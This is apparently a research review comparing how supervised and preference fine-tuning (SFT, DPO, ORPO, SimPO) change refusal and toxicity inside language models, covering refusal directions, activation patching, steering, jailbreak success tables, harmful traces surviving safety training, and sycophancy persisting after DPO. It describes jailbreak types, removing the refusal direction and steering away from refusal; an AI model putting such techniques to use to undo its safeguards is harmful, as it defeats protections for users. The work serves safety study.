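Raina and colleagues claim that preference methods "Learn to Behave, not to Believe". The interventions support part of this claim. GPT-2 Medium was still capable of producing toxic text after DPO, and subtracting one vector undid most of the measured change in behaviour in Llama-2-7B.

None of these experiments measured a belief. A language model's belief would have to be something like a representation of a claim that the model uses across many tasks. The toxicity experiments trained models to prefer one continuation of a Wikipedia sentence to another, and that preference involves no claim that could be true or false. A model with any values could also keep the ability to write insults, since it needs to represent insults to recognise them.

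A change can be easy to reverse without being shallow. Suppose a model assesses a request over 30 layers and then represents the result along one direction, which the last layers use to select a response. Subtracting that direction would reverse the response, however sophisticated the assessment was.

A better test would ask a model whether requests are harmful, before and after DPO, and check whether any change in its refusals came with a change in how it represents harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues came close to this with an experiment that used SFT rather than preference fine-tuning. The models began to comply with harmful requests while their internal harm score hardly changed, so the experiment separated behaviour from something closer to belief.

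The evidence for bypassing also comes only from a single task and from models of at most 8 billion parameters that were trained with DPO without prior SFT. It may not extend to refusal, because a model can avoid a swear word just by choosing a different next token, but to refuse a request it has to assess the request and then keep refusing for several sentences.

A single direction may be too simple even for toxicity. Yang and colleagues also tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, one each for strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms. They could no longer sort the neurons into consistent groups, because about 75% of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another.

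Neither Lee and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues trained an SFT model on the toxicity data for comparison, an omission that matters most for claims about preference fine-tuning in particular. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO made small, distributed changes because its loss discourages large departures from the reference model. They contrast this with Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that ordinary fine-tuning on artificial tasks mainly changed late layers. Yang and colleagues added a further KL penalty to DPO to protect the models' general language ability, which may partly explain the small weight changes in their experiments. Yang and colleagues expect SFT to work through distributed shifts too, whereas Lee and colleagues suggest that it may produce larger changes in fewer places.

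## Supervised and preference training compared inside the model

Yang and colleagues had no SFT model to compare with their DPO models, but two studies of refusal compare supervised and preference training directly. One trains a tiny transformer on an artificial language. The other trains three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, with ORPO as the preference method.

### An artificial language with unsafe instructions

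*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that whether a request is unsafe depends on the combination of its verb and object. Designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs is not. In the paper's artificial language, two operator tokens stand for the verb, and a random grammar generates 15 to 25 operand tokens that stand for the object. Each operator replaces every operand token with another according to a fixed rule, and the model follows the instruction by applying both rules. Of the ten operators in the safety data, two are always safe, two are always unsafe, and the other six are safe with some operands and unsafe with others. When the combination is unsafe, the model should output only a "null" token, which stands for a stock refusal.

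They taught a six-layer transformer of about 3 million parameters to follow these instructions, then trained copies of it with SFT, DPO or unlearning. Their unlearning method minimises the SFT loss on the right response minus a small multiple of the loss on the wrong one. Their version of DPO gives the preferred response 10 to 50 times as much weight as the rejected one, whereas standard DPO weights them equally. Their version should therefore be less likely than standard DPO to lower the probability of a preferred refusal.

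The attacks imitate common jailbreaks. One pairs an unsafe operator with a safe one, as when a user asks for a bomb's history and its design together. Another mixes safe and unsafe operands. A third uses an operator that was absent from the safety data but has the same effect as one that was present, much like translating a request into a rare language. The table gives, in per cent, the refusal rate on ordinary unsafe inputs, followed by the share of output tokens that carried out the instruction under each attack.

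| Training | Ordinary unsafe inputs refused | Mixed operators | Mixed operands | New operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99.8 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 99.6 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 99.9 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

A large difference between SFT and DPO appears under only one of the three attacks and is not visible in the refusal rate. The learning rate also affects how well DPO resists attack. When it was ten times smaller, DPO still refused every ordinary unsafe input, but the attack with mixed operators succeeded 56.1% of the time.

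These percentages seem to measure something close to a prefilling attack. On ordinary unsafe inputs, the SFT model refused 99.8% of the time but also scored 51.6% for carrying out the instruction, compared with 11.8% for the DPO model. A single response can't do both, so the second score probably comes from giving the model the correct harmful tokens so far and asking only for the next one. If so, the SFT model almost never began a harmful answer itself but often continued one it was given.

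### A weight change that acts on unsafe inputs

To find out what safety training had changed, Jain and colleagues subtracted the weights before it from the weights after it. They concentrated on the first matrix of the MLP in each of the last two layers. A standard decomposition splits the difference $\Delta W$ into parts, so that its effect on an activation $a$ is

$$\Delta W\,a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top a)\,u_i.$$

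Each $v_i$ is an input pattern, $u_i$ is the direction the change adds to the output when that pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that addition.

The patterns $v_i$ were strong in unsafe inputs and almost absent from safe ones, and the original matrix hardly used the directions $u_i$. Safe inputs therefore passed through these layers much as before, while unsafe inputs gained a component along $u_i$ and formed a separate cluster. Inputs from successful attacks contained only weak traces of $v_i$, so the model processed them as if they were safe. Jain and colleagues describe the weight changes as minimal, though their evidence is more about the direction of the change and which inputs it affects than about its size.

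All three methods produced this kind of change, but the clusters were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after SFT. Jain and colleagues then scaled the weight change using $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$, where $\alpha = 1$ gives the trained model. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 made the SFT model more resistant to attacks with little loss of performance on safe inputs, but did not do the same for the DPO or unlearning models. Moving the weights in a straight line from the SFT model to the unlearning model also gradually lowered attack success, without hurting ordinary performance along the way.

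These results suggest that SFT made much the same change as the other methods but stopped earlier. This may be because SFT's gradient shrinks once the model is almost certain to output the null token, while the DPO loss can still fall if the harmful answer becomes less likely.

A model with 3 million parameters that refuses by repeating a single token is very different from a chat assistant. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but by comparing Meta's base models with its chat models. This supports the general picture of safety training but doesn't show how SFT and DPO differ.

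### SFT, reasoning and ORPO on three open models

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B separately with plain SFT, ORPO and reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT), updating all the weights. In Ra-SFT, the model learns from explanations written by GPT-4o to explain whether a request is safe before answering it. Ra-SFT uses the same loss as plain SFT and differs only in the text the model imitates.

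They measured attack success on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, and over-refusal on the 250 safe questions in XSTest. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
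| | Ra-SFT | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | Ra-SFT | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | Ra-SFT | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO beat SFT on every measure in every model, although the gap in over-refusal for Gemma is small. A summary in the paper's appendix states that Ra-SFT reduced attack success the most, but in these results ORPO clearly did. Ra-SFT's advantage is that it refused fewer safe questions than ORPO in Gemma and Qwen.

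The training data differed between the methods, although Nguyen and colleagues say that only the training objective varied. SFT and Ra-SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. To build pairs for ORPO, Nguyen and colleagues matched the BeaverTails prompts with the original dataset and obtained 11,179 examples. This suggests that ORPO trained only on safety data, which made up a fifth of the data for the other methods. With the same batch size and number of passes, ORPO also made about 260 weight updates, and the others about 470. ORPO's lower attack success could therefore come from its preference term, its data or both.

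A difference in general ability supports the same conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues asked each model 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question. Llama scored 35.5% after SFT and 28.5% after ORPO, and the lower score is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few questions. Gemma scored about 53% after SFT and 45% after ORPO. Some of ORPO's resistance to attacks might come from the model becoming less able to give a useful harmful answer.

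The starting models may also differ. Nguyen and colleagues call all three base models, but they also describe Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model with a thinking mode, which normally comes from post-training. Before they trained it, Qwen3-8B resisted StrongREJECT much better than the other two. A starting model's history can affect preference training even when its effects aren't visible in scores after SFT. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), six variants of a model had closely matched refusal rates after SFT, then diverged under the same DPO recipe.

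### A large gap in scores and a smaller one in direction

Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction at every layer of each model from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In every trained model, the directions moved away from those of its starting model. In all three model families, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction.

The comparison is clearest in Gemma, where the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72 after the middle layers (angles of about 37 and 44 degrees). The directions are therefore related but far from identical. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, since recomputing a direction from resampled prompts gave similarities above 0.9. But in Qwen's early and middle layers, the resampled directions agreed only to about 0.7 to 0.8, so small differences between training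 methods there could be sampling error.

Two methods can differ widely in safety score and still have closer refusal directions than two methods with similar scores. On WildJailbreak, Qwen's attack success was 16.5 points lower after ORPO than after SFT, yet the directions for those two methods were relatively close. SFT and Ra-SFT differed by only 1.3 points, within the margin of error, but their directions were further apart. Qwen's over-refusal scores did differ between these two methods, at 62.4% after SFT and 24.0% after Ra-SFT, so a fuller set of behavioural tests would have shown that the models differed.

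Cosine similarity also doesn't account for length, so two models could use similar directions while one separates harmful from harmless prompts much more widely. That would resemble the difference of degree that Jain and colleagues found between SFT and their version of DPO. In Gemma's late layers, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts became unusually large relative to the size of the activations after ORPO.

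Ra-SFT's refusal direction may differ from the others partly because of when the model decides whether to refuse. The Gemma and Qwen versions write their reasoning before they answer, whether the request is harmful or not. If the directions were extracted at the end of the prompt, the SFT and ORPO models were about to refuse or comply, while the Ra-SFT models were about to start reasoning. Llama provides a partial check, because its Ra-SFT version often refused direct harmful requests without visible reasoning, yet its direction still differed more from the other two than those two did from each other. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates a distinct pathway to refusal. At the least, changing the text that the model learns to imitate altered the refusal direction more than replacing SFT with ORPO did.

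### Attention heads and MLP layers

To map the refusal circuits, Nguyen and colleagues patched activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones. If $L$ is the score of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest compliance token, a component's effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}.$$

An effect of 1 means that replacing this component alone makes the model treat the harmful prompt like the harmless one. Components with positive effects therefore support refusal, and those with negative effects work against it.

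The largest effects were in the late layers after every kind of training. The table lists the strongest component in each model. The number in brackets is the correlation between the original ranking of components and rankings from resampled prompts, where 1 means the order never changed.

| Model | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 30, head 25 (0.75) | Layer 31, MLP (0.81) | Layer 29, MLP (0.63) |
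| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 40, MLP (0.45) | Layer 39, MLP (0.93) | Layer 38, MLP (0.39) |
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 32, MLP (0.79) | Layer 31, MLP (0.90) | Layer 32, MLP (0.87) |

In Llama, the strongest component after SFT was an attention head that worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.33. Its effect shrank to −0.20 after Ra-SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. After Ra-SFT, one MLP dominated with an effect of +0.90, while ORPO spread its effects over several MLPs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the attention head's weaker effect may explain why attacks succeeded less often. Removing the head from the SFT model and repeating the attacks would test this directly.

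Only Llama shifted from a head to MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects after all three kinds of training, and the MLP in layer 32 ranked highest after both SFT and ORPO. In Gemma, every component tested after SFT and ORPO supported refusal, with effects between +0.24 and +0.47. Five such effects would add up to more than 1, the whole difference, so the components must partly duplicate each other. After Ra-SFT, one MLP in Gemma worked strongly against refusal (−0.44), and attention heads had almost no effect.

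The correlations for Gemma after SFT and ORPO are low, so layer 40 and layer 38 are nearly arbitrary choices from a group of similar components. These low correlations are consistent with the claim that refusal is spread evenly, but they mean that the top-ranked component can't be used to distinguish the two methods.

Refusals also varied more than they should have between repeated runs. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint twice with the same settings, and 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refusal to compliance. That is more than the 4.4-point gap in over-refusal between Gemma's SFT and ORPO models. Refusals of harmless prompts also affect the patching results, because they bring $L_{\text{harmless}}$ closer to $L_{\text{harmful}}$. Each component's effect is divided by the difference between the two, so a smaller difference makes every effect look larger.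 This could have inflated Gemma's uniformly positive effects.

None of this covers RLHF, because Nguyen and colleagues left out methods that generate new responses during training, which would have made the data differ between models. Work on mathematical reasoning suggests that the difference between these online methods and DPO matters. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) found that online training consistently strengthened and diversified activity along the connections between components, while DPO had weaker or inconsistent effects. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a study in which SFT and DPO both improved a model's use of context mostly by reusing mechanisms it already had.

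### Steering towards and away from refusal

Nguyen and colleagues then steered each model along its own refusal direction and compared two sets of layers in Gemma and Qwen. In the "recognition" layers, the refusal direction was longest relative to the activations. In the "execution" layers, patching had the largest effect. These names reflect a hypothesis about what the layers do. Each cell gives the percentage without steering and at the greatest steering strength.

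| Model and layers steered | Attack success, WildJailbreak | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma SFT, recognition | 43.2 → 35.2 | 52.5 → 53.0 |
| Gemma SFT, execution | 43.2 → 39.6 | 53.5 → 55.5 |
| Gemma Ra-SFT, recognition | 36.0 → 17.2 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
| Gemma Ra-SFT, execution | 38.0 → 32.8 | 41.0 → 40.5 |
| Qwen SFT, recognition | 32.8 → 5.6 | 59.0 → 30.0 |
| Qwen SFT, execution | 31.2 → 20.4 | 58.5 → 59.0 |
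| Qwen ORPO, recognition | 16.4 → 7.6 | 49.5 → 34.0 |
| Qwen ORPO, execution | 18.8 → 8.4 | 57.0 → 56.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that steering the recognition layers is consistently more effective. The Qwen ORPO model is an exception, since steering its execution layers reduced attack success slightly more and left MMLU accuracy intact. Its results call for caution, however, because its MMLU accuracy at zero steering strength was 49.5% with one set of layers and 57.0% with the other. These figures should match, since nothing is added to the activations at zero strength. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their steering code can change results by itself. Each figure also comes from a single run, with 250 prompts for attack success.

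Steering the Qwen SFT model along its own refusal direction, at half the maximum strength in the recognition layers, was enough to cut its attack success to 15.6%, about level with the unsteered ORPO model. Its MMLU accuracy stayed at 59.5%. The steered model probably would not match ORPO's lower over-refusal, because the SFT model already refused nearly twice as many safe questions as ORPO and steering pushed it further towards refusal. In Gemma, even the strongest steering left the SFT model's attack success at 35.2%, far above ORPO's 3.4%, so a stronger signal along that direction does not seem to explain ORPO's advantage there.

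Steering the Gemma ORPO model away from refusal reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4% and raised attack success only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In the Qwen SFT model, the same approach reduced over-refusal from 63.6% to 44.0% but raised attack success from 31.2% to 39.6%.

A small push was enough to stop the Llama models from giving usable answers. MMLU accuracy fell from 35.5% to 0% in the SFT model and from 28.5% to 0% in the ORPO model, while random guessing would give 25%. Nguyen and colleagues infer that safety and knowledge overlap inside Llama. A simpler possibility is that they didn't adjust the strength of the push for the size of each model's activations, so the same nominal strength could disturb Llama much more than Gemma.

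They also tried steering single attention heads, with little success. In Gemma's ORPO model, steering one head away from refusal raised over-refusal from 30.8% to 33.2%. They attribute Gemma's resistance to the "Hydra effect", in which other components compensate for a change in one. In Llama's SFT model, steering head 25 produced the word "I" over and over. But at zero steering strength that model only repeated the question, so the code had broken it before any steering, and the result is no evidence about what the head does.

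### A three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues propose that safe alignment should have three properties, and argue that no method they tested achieves all of them:

- Refusal should not depend on a few components.
- Steering a model towards safety should preserve its general ability.
- Small, local edits should be able to correct its safety behaviour.

They call this a trilemma, which implies that the properties conflict. There is good reason to expect that for one pair, because if many components duplicate each other's contribution to refusal, editing one should have little effect. The Gemma ORPO model fits this pattern. Its refusal was spread out, and steering whole layers helped while editing one head did not.

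There is no comparable reason why preserving ability should conflict with either of the other properties. Nguyen and colleagues say that ORPO fails to preserve ability because it refuses too many safe questions, but their criterion doesn't measure over-refusal. Gemma's ORPO model passes by their own definition, since its MMLU accuracy stayed between 44% and 47% during layer steering. They object to Ra-SFT because writing out the reasoning means each answer takes more computation, which is a practical drawback but not one of the three properties. The experiments show that none of nine trained models had everything Nguyen and colleagues wanted, but they don't rule out that another method or dataset could achieve it.

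### Whether circuits predict weaknesses

Nguyen and colleagues claim that circuits predict weaknesses that behavioural tests miss. To support this, they linked the circuits to attack success in seven classes of StrongREJECT prompts, with 60 prompts in each. After SFT, role-play prompts succeeded 65% of the time against Llama, and prompts that reframed the request succeeded about 50–60% of the time against Gemma. Qwen resisted such prompts better but was weaker against encoded requests, such as text without vowels. These vowelless prompts still succeeded 18.3% of the time against Qwen's ORPO version, making up about 11 of the 16 successful attacks.

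Their explanation is that attention heads are sensitive to wording, so a model that relies on heads is easier to fool by rewording, while one that relies on MLPs is easier to fool with encodings. They proposed this after they had both sets of results, so they did not test it as a prediction. They found the weaknesses with a behavioural test.

Gemma is also a counterexample. After SFT, the effects on refusal were spread evenly rather than concentrated in attention heads, and an MLP ranked highest. Yet reworded prompts got past it about as often as they got past Llama. The ORPO version had almost the same even pattern but blocked all 420 prompts. The similar circuit descriptions gave no reason to expect such different attack success rates, 31% after SFT and 0% after ORPO.

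Qwen may also have been weaker simply because it was better at decoding than Llama and Gemma. A model can give a harmful answer to an encoded request only if it can read the code, and encoded requests already succeeded against Qwen more than 70% of the time before Nguyen and colleagues trained it.

In a fair test, researchers would use only a new model's circuit to predict which attacks should work on it, and would record their predictions before running the attacks. These predictions would also need to be more accurate than ones based on the model's overall attack success rate. To test whether a difference in circuits causes a difference in robustness, researchers could use the method in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), which copies the activations of selected neurons from a DPO model into its SFT predecessor at every token the SFT model generates. If the patched SFT model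 then resisted attacks that had worked on it before, those neurons would account for at least part of the robustness that preference training had added.

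## Models with equal safety scores and different internals

Nguyen and colleagues' SFT and ORPO models differed in both their safety scores and their circuits. Two models with the same score are a harder case, because a developer who saw only the scores would have no sign that the models differed internally.

Several recent studies build pairs of models with equal safety scores and different internals. They create the internal difference through earlier harmful training, different pretraining text or different ways of undoing safety training. Only one informal set of experiments creates it with preference fine-tuning. The evidence therefore shows more about what safety scores can miss than about how supervised fine-tuning and preference fine-tuning differ.

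### Hazardous words behind a refusal

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on safe responses to 1,000 prompts. They fine-tuned another copy of the same model on harmful responses first, then gave it the same safety training. They ran this experiment three times at each of three Qwen1.5 sizes (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters). Every stage was SFT, so the results don't concern preference fine-tuning.

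After safety training, both copies refused almost all of the 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. The average attack success rate was between zero and 0.4%, or one or two requests at most.

To look behind the refusals, the researchers used a relative of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. For an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, it gives every token a score:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell).$$

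The matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ would affect the last layer, averaged over samples of ordinary text. Applying $J_\ell$ to an activation gives a vector, which the model's final rescaling and output matrix $U$ turn into token scores. If $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged, this procedure is the ordinary logit lens.

The researchers kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens at each layer, at four points between the first word of the response and three quarters of the way through it. They gave a judge model only the prompt, its hazard category and one token at a time. The judge classified each token by whether it named something concretely harmful in the context of the request, and whether it described a harmful goal or a means of achieving one. Words that only signalled danger or caution did not count.

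At every size, the copy with harmful training had more hazardous words per list, averaged over 800 prompts and the layers between 45% and 90% of the way through the network. The difference was largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.106 words per list of 20, or one extra word in every nine or ten lists. It peaked at 0.255 near the middle of that model. For the other two sizes, the difference averaged about 0.07 across the eight types of hazard.

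The copy with harmful training had the higher count in 21 of the 24 comparisons, which covered eight types of hazard at three model sizes.

### How far to trust the word counts

Human annotators checked some of the judge's decisions and agreed that 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms were concretely harmful. They did not check whether the judge had correctly identified goals and means.

The size of the difference depends heavily on which version of the lens is used. Yang, Yan and colleagues compared three versions on one training run per model size. The table gives the number of extra hazardous words per list in the copy with harmful training.

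| Lens | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens fitted to each copy | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| Jacobian lens fitted to the original model | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
| Ordinary logit lens | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

The experiment is better evidence that a difference exists than of how large it is. The ordinary logit lens showed no difference in the smallest model, and in the 4-billion-parameter model the largest estimate is about six times the smallest.

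The wording of the refusals could also contribute. Each copy processed its own response, so if one copy's refusals mentioned the crime more often, hazardous words might rank higher in its lists. Having both copies process the same refusal would remove this possibility.

A more basic problem is that one copy had more training. A third copy, given 1,000 harmless examples before its safety training, would have shown how much of the difference came from the harmful content. The safety training was also brief, with about 16 weight updates at the reported batch sizes, compared with 250 in the harmful stage. Longer safety training might have left fewer traces of the harmful training.

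The paper illustrates its finding with words such as "credentials", which the lens listed when the model refused a prompt and which the model later used in a harmful answer. But the word appeared in only 1 of the 72 lists for that prompt, and the researchers chose their examples after seeing the later answers. They also don't report whether the same words appeared in the lists for the copy without harmful training.

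### Harmful behaviour returns faster

The researchers then trained both copies on harmful examples again. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, after different numbers of examples, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Earlier training | 0 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Safe only | 0.2 | 18.5 | 22.9 | 26.7 |
| | Harmful, then safe | 0.4 | 25.4 | 30.1 | 29.6 |
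| 4B | Safe only | 0.2 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.7 |
| | Harmful, then safe | 0.0 | 44.8 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| 7B | Safe only | 0.1 | 43.3 | 49.5 | 45.8 |
| | Harmful, then safe | 0.0 | 47.3 | 54.4 | 51.5 |

The result is clearest in the 4-billion-parameter model, where 200 examples affected the copy with earlier harmful training much more than the other. By 800 examples, the two copies were level. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap after 200 examples was smaller than the variation between runs.

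Faster relearning could mean that safety training left a general tendency towards harmful answers in place, or that the model had memorised the examples. Yang, Yan and colleagues describe only one set of 1,000 prompts with harmful responses, so the later training apparently reused text that one copy had already been trained on. The attack success rate comes from other requests, which rules out pure recitation, but new harmful examples would have been a better test.

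It is also unclear whether the hazardous words are connected to the faster return. The three model sizes ranked in the same order on the difference in word counts and the gap after 200 examples, with the 4-billion-parameter model highest on both, but three sizes would match by chance one time in six. The paper describes a more detailed test of this connection, using separate prompts, but reports no result from it.

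### Equal after SFT, unequal after DPO

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the hidden difference comes from pretraining, and DPO is one of the tests that reveal it. The researchers made six copies of OLMo-2-1B, a model of about 1 billion parameters, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, using a different kind of text for each. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

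All six copies then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse. The web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy 88.2%. These two copies also scored within about a point of each other on general ability and on following instructions.

The researchers then trained both copies with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of general preference pairs rated by AI models. The pairs were not about safety, but both copies refused fewer harmful requests as a side effect. The researchers repeated the test with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to arithmetic tasks. The table shows the fall in refusal rate in percentage points, averaged over three sets of harmful requests and three runs.

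| Further training | Web-text copy | Safety-text copy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |

The safety-text copy lost fewer refusals every time, even though it started slightly lower. The two copies' refusal rates were about 57% and 64% after DPO on UltraFeedback, and 80.4% and 81.4% after DPO on the Chatbot Arena votes. Judged only by the final scores in the Chatbot Arena case, the two copies would again have seemed much the same.

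The six copies' scores after SFT were close but not identical. A statistical comparison gives F = 3.3, just above the usual significance threshold of about 3.1 for six groups of three runs. These differences are far too small to explain the later gap. The choice of scorer does not explain it either, because a trained classifier agreed with the string matching used for the main results on 97–99% of responses and found a similar gap.

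The researchers also compared the internals of the two copies in one run. DPO had changed the weights of both by almost the same amount and shifted their activations by similar amounts. A probe based on the refusal direction did not cleanly separate the two copies. These measurements were therefore no better than the safety scores at explaining why one copy kept more of its refusals. Other internal measurements might do better, but examining activations does not guarantee finding the difference that matters.

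The order of the pretraining text mattered. Among copies trained on both safety text and filtered web text, the one trained on the safety text last lost 34.8 points on XSTest's unsafe questions, while the one trained on it first lost 50.7. A copy trained on text about values and rules for AI gained no consistent protection, although that text contained more refusal phrases than the safety text, so the number of refusals doesn't explain the protection from safety text.

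Keeping more refusals did not clearly make the safety-text copy safer. After DPO on UltraFeedback, it also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier's harmfulness scores for the two copies' outputs differed weakly at most.

The effect may not apply to fully pretrained models either. When the researchers started from a checkpoint with 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, the safety text reduced the loss of refusals by only about half a point. At that stage, 500 million tokens are a tiny fraction of the model's training data. Matching the original proportion would take a window of about 40 billion tokens, which they did not test.

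### Three ways to become equally harmful

Models can also have equally bad scores for different reasons. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, studied versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had lost their safety behaviour through harmful SFT, through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, or through removal of the refusal direction from the weights. All three methods produced near-maximum harmfulness scores on two sets of requests. The reinforcement learning used rewards from a judge model applying written rules, with no training on comparisons, so it was not RLHF in the usual sense.

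When prompted to assess the harmful requests instead of answering them, the models trained with reinforcement learning still rated them as serious policy violations that a safe assistant should refuse. Their ratings almost matched the original models', while the SFT models' judgements collapsed. The reinforcement learning models could evidently still recognise harmful requests but no longer refused them, which fits the earlier evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

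Kabir and Tiganj also asked each model to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering. The table gives average harmfulness on AdvBench, on a scale of 1 to 5, with and without this instruction. It also gives compliance with a different pool of harmful requests, drawn largely from HarmBench, and accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems.

| Model and training | AdvBench, direct | AdvBench, after reflection | HarmBench pool | GSM8K |
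|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT | 4.8 | 4.1 | 67.3% | 74.6% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 | 74.4% | 83.7% |
| Llama, SFT | 4.9 | 2.5 | 46.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 2.7 | 80.7% | 77.5% |

In Qwen, reflection eliminated harmful answers after reinforcement learning but had little effect after SFT. In Llama, it reduced harmfulness by 2.4 points after SFT and by 2.3 after reinforcement learning, so Kabir and Tiganj's conclusion that SFT models hardly respond to reflection is wrong for Llama. The instruction to reflect worked on Llama's SFT model even though that model judged harm poorly.

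The methods also differed in their internal effects. Measured by CKA, activations stayed closest to the original model's after reinforcement learning and changed most after SFT. When Kabir and Tiganj restored the refusal direction to its original strength while the models ran, refusals largely returned in the models that had lost that direction, returned only partly after reinforcement learning, and did not return after SFT.

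Much of the contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning may come from how heavily each model was trained. The Llama SFT model scored 2.4% on maths problems, down from 76.9%, and solved no programming tasks. A model this damaged could fail to judge harm because it fails at nearly everything. SFT also took much larger steps than reinforcement learning. There were no repeat runs. Kabir and Tiganj explain that stopping SFT earlier would have done less damage but left the model less compliant than the others. Matching the scores therefore required training the SFT models until other abilities suffered.

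The two Llama models in the table are almost tied on AdvBench, but their safety scores differ on the HarmBench pool, where the SFT model complied with 46.0% of requests and the other model with 80.7%.

The models' self-descriptions were of little use in telling them apart. Sample responses from the Qwen versions generally described the model as very likely to refuse harmful requests. Responses from several of the harmful Llama versions described the model as more compliant than a typical assistant, but so did responses from the original Llama.

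### Sycophancy after DPO

*I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, an undated blog post by a single author, describes an informal experiment in which DPO did produce the matching score. The experiment concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. The author first used SFT to make Qwen3-8B more sycophantic, which raised its overall score from 0.256 to 0.467. Training it with DPO to prefer honest answers then brought the score back down to 0.268.

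A probe trained on the sycophantic SFT model still partly worked on the DPO model, with an AUC of 0.677, compared with 0.611 on the original model. The DPO model also became sycophantic again much faster. Five further training steps affected it more than 50 steps affected the original model.

Both results suggest that DPO did not remove all the effects of the earlier training, but neither is strong evidence. The two AUC values are fairly close, and the probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. The retraining reused the earlier sycophantic data, so the DPO model may have memorised the examples. The behavioural scores also did not fully match. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the DPO model's sycophancy score was 0.447, compared with 0.393 for the original. A developer who looked at that part of the test would have seen that the recovery was incomplete.

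A second post, *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It*, repeated the repair with SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference model and averages log-probability over the length of the response. Sycophancy fell to 0.176, and the old probe's AUC fell to 0.503, which is about chance. The post suggests that DPO's reference model, here the sycophantic model, keeps the internals from changing.

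Other explanations are just as plausible. SimPO also differs from DPO in its treatment of length and its training settings, and it produced a lower sycophancy score, so the two methods were not compared at equal scores. The probe's task also changed, because it had to predict each model's own sycophantic answers, which were fewer after SimPO and may have had different causes. New probes trained on the SimPO model could still predict sycophancy, even with the strongest direction removed. There was no retraining test for SimPO, so it is unknown whether sycophancy would also have returned quickly.

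### Would broader behavioural tests have been enough?

One could object that these studies used too few behavioural tests, and that a wider set would have revealed the differences without any need to examine activations. The table sorts the reported differences by what it took to find them.

| Study | New prompts | Further training | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Yan and colleagues | None reported | Harmful answers return faster | Slightly more hazardous words in the lists |
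| *Similar Models Learn Differently* | None clear after SFT | One copy loses fewer refusals | No clear difference found |
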